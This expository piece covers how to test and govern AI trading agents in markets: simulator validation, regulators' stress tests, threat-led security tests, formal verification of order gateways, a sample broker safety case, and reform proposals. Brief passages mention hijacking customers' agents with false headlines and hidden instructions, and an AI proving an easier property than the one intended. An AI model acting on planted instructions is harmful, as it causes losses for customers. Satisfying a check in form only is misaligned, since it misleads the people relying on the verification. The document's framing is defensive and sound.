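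A simulator also needs testing. In their review *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, Choi and Choi (2026) complain that researchers have long confused calibration with validation. Calibration means adjusting a model's settings until its output resembles known data, while validation means checking whether the model is good enough for its intended use, which requires evidence not already used in calibration. Even simple models with a few types of trader can reproduce the bubbles, sudden crashes and bursts of volatility found in real markets, so a realistic-looking crash is weak evidence that a simulation models the cause correctly.

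A standard formula that Choi and Choi discuss helps to explain the danger. It describes how traders choose between strategies according to recent profits. With two strategies, the share of traders who pick the more profitable one is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where d is the gap in profits and β (beta) measures how readily traders switch. Here are two markets with different values of β:

| | Small gap, d = 0.1 | Large gap, d = 1 |
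|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 52% | 73% |
| β = 3 | 57% | 95% |

On calm days the two markets look so similar that a researcher with noisy data might not be able to tell them apart. In a crisis, 27% of traders in the first market still take the other side of the trade, compared with only 5% in the second.

Researchers could calibrate a simulator on ordinary days and test whether it predicts a day left out of the calibration, such as August 24, 2015. Passing that test would be impressive, but it would not show that the simulator can predict how AI agents trade, because the traders that day were people and conventional algorithms. The best data on AI agents probably come from the small live accounts they already trade. A broker could compare the orders its customers' agents placed after a news story with the orders simulated agents place after the same story.

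Choi and Choi warn that a model that is detailed in every part, with complex traders, a realistic exchange and a realistic network of connections, would be hard to calibrate and interpret and would take a lot of computing power to run.

Simulations rank safeguards more reliably than they predict how often a market will crash. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, changing only the timing of decisions prevented most crashes with 400 agents. Their finding that a freeze is safer than a forced sale depends much less on such details, because a freeze adds no sales to a falling market.

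### System-wide stress exercises

An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank would survive a hypothetical shock. In a system-wide exercise, the organisers present many firms with the same shock, ask what each would do, and add up the answers. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £1 billion by selling bonds to banks, and the banks together would buy only £4 billion. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but £6 billion of bonds would have no buyer. The organisers can then tell the firms about the shortfall in demand and ask what they would do next.

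The Bank of England finished its first such exercise in 2024, and its second, on private markets, is due to end in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the third, but that the Bank had not decided. The current scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests whether investors have paid too much for AI shares, not whether AI agents would all sell at once.

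In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the Bank of England and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. In a reply dated April 1, the Bank rejected the charge that it was waiting to see what happened. It agreed that stress tests were valuable but didn't promise one devoted to AI. It said it was already analysing scenarios, working on simulations of herding, and adding AI to cyber and operational tests.

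*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but was more critical of the Treasury. The committee wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' oversight by the end of 2026. The minister, Lucy Rigby, said the first decisions would come that year but wouldn't name the companies.

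The committee then wrote to the Bank about advanced AI and cybersecurity on June 25, and Bailey (2026) replied on July 9. In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience would include a scenario based on the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also planned a December exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

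The committee therefore got roughly half of what it wanted. The 2027 test should measure how quickly firms can restore payments or account access after an attack, but it may not show how share prices move when thousands of agents read the same false report, which is closer to the committee's original request.

A market exercise would also need a new method. Past exercises relied on asking managers what they would do, but managers can't reliably predict what a language model will do. Firms would have to run their actual agents on the scenario and submit the resulting orders. Retail customers' agents have no manager to ask, so brokers would have to provide a sample of them. Even then, an exercise would be a good way to find conflicting plans but not to estimate how often crashes will happen, because it runs a single scenario once.

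### Threat-led security tests

Security testers can look for inputs that a random trial would miss. In CBEST, the Bank of England's framework for such tests, one team studies who is likely to attack a firm and how. A second team then attacks the firm's live systems as those attackers would, usually without most of the firm's staff knowing. The test produces a list of weaknesses to repair. The EU's DORA law requires similar tests of selected financial firms, normally at least every three years, and the simulated attack must last at least 12 weeks.

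If the testers get in, they have found a real weakness, and nobody has to argue about whether a simulation was realistic. If they fail, the firm learns only that one team didn't find a way in with the skills and time it had.

By the third year after a test, an attacker may also have far better tools than the testers had. At the faster of the AI Security Institute's two estimated rates, the length of hacking task that an AI model can complete would grow about 200-fold in the three years between tests. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect changes in what attackers can do. A joint group of authorities and firms has also published two severe cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology, so that firms can prepare between formal tests.

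A sensible next step would be to have AI agents continuously search an isolated copy of the firm's systems for weaknesses, and have people try the promising ones on the live systems. The break-ins during AI developers' own tests in 2026 are a good reason to keep such agents off the internet, and the firm's live systems are connected to other firms. The live systems still need testing because a threat-led test gets much of its value from using them.

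These tests also concentrate on the firm's own computers. An attacker may be able to make a customer's agent sell by planting a news story, without entering the broker's network. A test for a broker with AI agents should therefore include false headlines and hidden instructions, as well as attempts to steal passwords.

### Formal verification

In formal verification, an engineer writes a specification of exactly what a program must do, then proves mathematically that the program does it for every possible input, so there is no need to count trials. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

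A broker's cap on the value of each order makes a simple example. Let q be the number of shares, P the price and L the limit. The gateway follows one rule:

accept the order if q × P ≤ L; otherwise reject it.

The property to prove is that the gateway never accepts an order above the limit, L. The program has only two branches. In the first, the order's value has just passed the comparison with L, so it can't be above the limit. In the second, the gateway accepts nothing. The proof covers every possible order, including those from an attacker.

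The real code is harder because computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space. Suppose the gateway calculates in cents and keeps the result in 32 binary digits, so any total that reaches 4,294,967,296 starts again from zero. An order for 859,000 shares at $50 is worth 4,295,000,000 cents, or $42.95 million. The computer stores

4,295,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 32,704 cents,

which is $327.04. A gateway with a $12,000 limit would accept the order. Thousands of tests with ordinary orders would miss this mistake, but an engineer who tried to prove the property for the actual code would find that the proof fails.

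The specification can also be wrong. A gateway that received a false price of −1, as Citigroup's software did in 2022, would value every order below zero and accept it, and the theorem would still be true. The specification should also have required a recent, positive price.

Passmore and Ignatovich (2017), in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, describe applying these methods to the rules of real exchanges and private trading venues, using their company's tool, Imandra. For example, they check whether a venue ranks orders consistently. If order A has priority over B, and B over C, then A should have priority over C. Otherwise the ranking can go in circles, and who trades first may depend on the sequence in which the computer compares the orders. Imandra searches for three orders that break this rule, and any it finds give the venue a concrete example to fix.

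Sarswat and Singh (2020), in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, proved properties of the auctions that exchanges use to open and close trading. One is that no buyer pays more than they bid and no seller receives less than they asked. Another is fairness, meaning that a buyer with a lower bid never trades ahead of one with a higher bid.

Exact definitions also expose conflicts between goals. Suppose two buyers bid $10 and $7 for one share each, and two sellers ask $9 and $6. Pairing $10 with $9 and $7 with $6 produces two trades. An auction with a single price for everyone can arrange only one, because the second buyer won't pay more than $7 and the first seller won't accept less than $9. An exchange therefore has to choose between the most trades and a single price, however good its software is.

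In later work with Garg and Raja, Sarswat and Singh ran a verified auction program on real exchange data to check the exchange's results. This seems especially practical because a regulator can find errors without inspecting or replacing the exchange's software. Such a check still wouldn't have prevented NYSE's failure in 2023, because a proof that an auction calculates the right price doesn't guarantee that the auction takes place.

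The claim that a market stays stable can't be proved until "stable" is defined, perhaps as no share falling more than 10% in ten minutes. Under that definition, the claim is false for any exchange that lets people sell freely, because enough permitted orders can always use up the bids. An engineer can prove that no trade takes place outside a price band, but not that the band prevents panic. That depends on people and programs outside the exchange, and nobody has a specification for those. The lack of a specification also rules out a proof that an LLM agent trades sensibly. It is more practical to verify the gateway and let it limit the agent.

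The main objection to such proofs used to be the labour they required. Klein and colleagues (2009) needed about 20 person-years to write proofs for roughly 8,700 lines of code, the core of an operating system called seL4. AI models can now write long computer-checked proofs, which removes much of that labour. The broker doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, since the checking program rejects any invalid step. A firm can also ask for a new proof whenever it changes the code, which was seldom practical before.

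Most of the human work now goes into the specification, because a person still has to decide what the program should do. An AI told to prove a gateway safe might prove something easier, such as that the gateway never accepts an order while it is switched off, and a proof checker would approve that proof. Someone who understands trading therefore has to read the statement being proved, even if nobody reads the millions of steps in the proof.

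### A safety case for a broker

A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written safety cases. Each claim comes with the threat it covers, the evidence for it, the remaining doubt, and an event that would be grounds for withdrawing approval.

Take a broker that wants to admit 1,000 customers' AI agents, each with $2,000 in cash. The agents can't borrow, trade options or sell shares they don't own. Here is how its case might look for a thinly traded company whose shares cost $50:

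| Claim | Threat | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Withdraw approval if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customer loses more than the cash in the account | A faulty or hijacked agent | Proof that the gateway rejects orders the account can't pay for; attack tests on the systems that feed it | The gateway may receive a wrong balance or price | It accepts one order the account can't pay for |
| The broker can cut off all agents within ten seconds | Runaway orders | 299 successful drills | Drills may be easier than a real emergency | One drill fails |
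| A rush to sell by all the agents lowers the share price by at most 3% | Herding | Proof that they never own more than 5,000 shares in total; simulations of selling 5,000 | Real buyers may disappear; other brokers have agents too | The agents' sales coincide with a larger fall |
| The broker can trace every order to a customer and a model | Manipulation | Audits of 299 random orders | Customers may misreport which model they use | An order can't be traced |

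For the third claim, a proof and a simulation can support each other. Without a cap, 1,000 accounts could spend $2 million on 40,000 of the company's shares. The gateway tracks the agents' combined holding and rejects purchases that would take it above 5,000 shares. Since the holding always stays between zero and 5,000, the agents' sales over any period can exceed their purchases by at most 5,000 shares. The cap therefore limits a rush to sell without preventing any customer from selling.

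The proof doesn't cover how far 5,000 shares would move the price. The broker needs a simulation to estimate that, and the estimate could be wrong. The broker must also count shares that customers transfer in from elsewhere, or the total could exceed the cap. Only a regulator's system-wide exercise could show what agents at other brokers would do in the same minute.

The second claim rests on the formula for records with no failures, so a failed drill should suspend approval even after years of success. Once the fault is repaired, the broker needs 299 new drills without a failure, because it is testing a changed system. If it attributes the failure to chance and changes nothing, it needs 473 drills in total, with no second failure, to support the same 1% bound.

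The fourth claim is deliberately modest because TradeGauntlet's automated search found strategies that fixed surveillance rules never caught, so a broker shouldn't claim that it will detect all manipulation. Tracing an order is easier and still useful afterwards. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The broker knows for certain who the customer is but may have to rely on what the customer says about the model.

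If the supplier updates the model, the first two claims still hold because they don't depend on how the agent behaves. The proven cap behind the third also still holds, but the broker should rerun any simulation that used the old model. This is a good reason to base as much of the case as possible on the gateway.

Safety cases have failed before. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. A broker that earns money from agents' trades has a similar temptation, so someone else should approve its safety case, preferably someone who gains nothing from the product's launch.

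### Two programmes of reform

A safety case covers one firm, but two groups have made the most detailed proposals for the wider system. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, argues that existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes new markets designed for AI agents from the start. The main risk it addresses is that many limited agents could together become as capable as a human at nearly everything, without anyone intending it.

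Both groups want circuit breakers. Cecchetti and colleagues would have them cover more situations and act more often, probably with the help of AI. They acknowledge that prices may become less stable near a threshold and that trading may move to countries with looser rules. Tomašev and colleagues would start with smaller steps, such as limiting the activity of particular agents or charging them more per transaction, and pause the whole system only if those failed. Their triggers include a sudden rise in dealings between agents, which could give a warning before prices move. Gradual steps seem better for a stock market too, provided the exchange can tell which orders come from agents.

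They also agree that whoever profits from AI should have something to lose. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements for AI suppliers, but say the law must first make clear who is responsible when an AI does harm. Tomašev and colleagues would make an agent's owner deposit a stake before the agent takes on high-consequence tasks, and forfeit the stake if the agent behaves maliciously or negligently.

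Stakes get expensive quickly. If misconduct gains G dollars and the chance of being caught is c, the stake S deters a calculating owner only if

c × S > G.

Deterring a trick that earns $1,000 and has a 10% chance of detection requires a stake of more than $10,000. The average customer with an agentic account at Robinhood had about $1,700 in it this autumn. A deposit that large would keep out most small customers, including honest ones, and would do little to prevent accidents. Staking also requires a reliable judge. Tomašev and colleagues propose an independent AI overseer but acknowledge that AI judges could be manipulated.

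The European proposals focus mainly on the cost to supervisors. Cecchetti and colleagues describe an "arms race" in which authorities need skilled staff and ideally their own AI systems, but have tight budgets and compete with banks and technology companies for the same people. They suggest pooling resources across European authorities and adjusting the capital and ready cash that financial firms must hold to account for faster runs and more frequent cyber-attacks. They don't estimate what these measures would cost.

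The DeepMind proposals put more of the burden on the agents and their users. Separating an agent market from the real economy makes it safer but less useful, since agents confined to it can't buy shares in real companies for their users. Human approval becomes impractical when agents make too many decisions. Safety checks also slow agents down, so a careful agent may lose business to a reckless one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers would pay extra for certified agents, which is more plausible for a pension fund than for someone choosing a free app.

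The paper acknowledges that its four layers (market design, safer agents, monitoring and regulation) work well only if they fail for different reasons. If every layer relied on the same AI model, they could all share a flaw, as the main system and its identical backup did at NATS.

The European programme is more realistic for stock markets because it builds on existing exchanges and regulators, but it lacks a good way to identify agents. Cecchetti and colleagues propose labels that would tell investors when a fund or an insurer uses AI, but these wouldn't help an exchange that receives a thousand similar orders. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner. If brokers recorded that identity on each order, together with the model and its version, supervisors could find out whether the thousand orders had a common source. This would require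 some new reporting and reduce privacy somewhat, but it seems much less burdensome than the other proposals.
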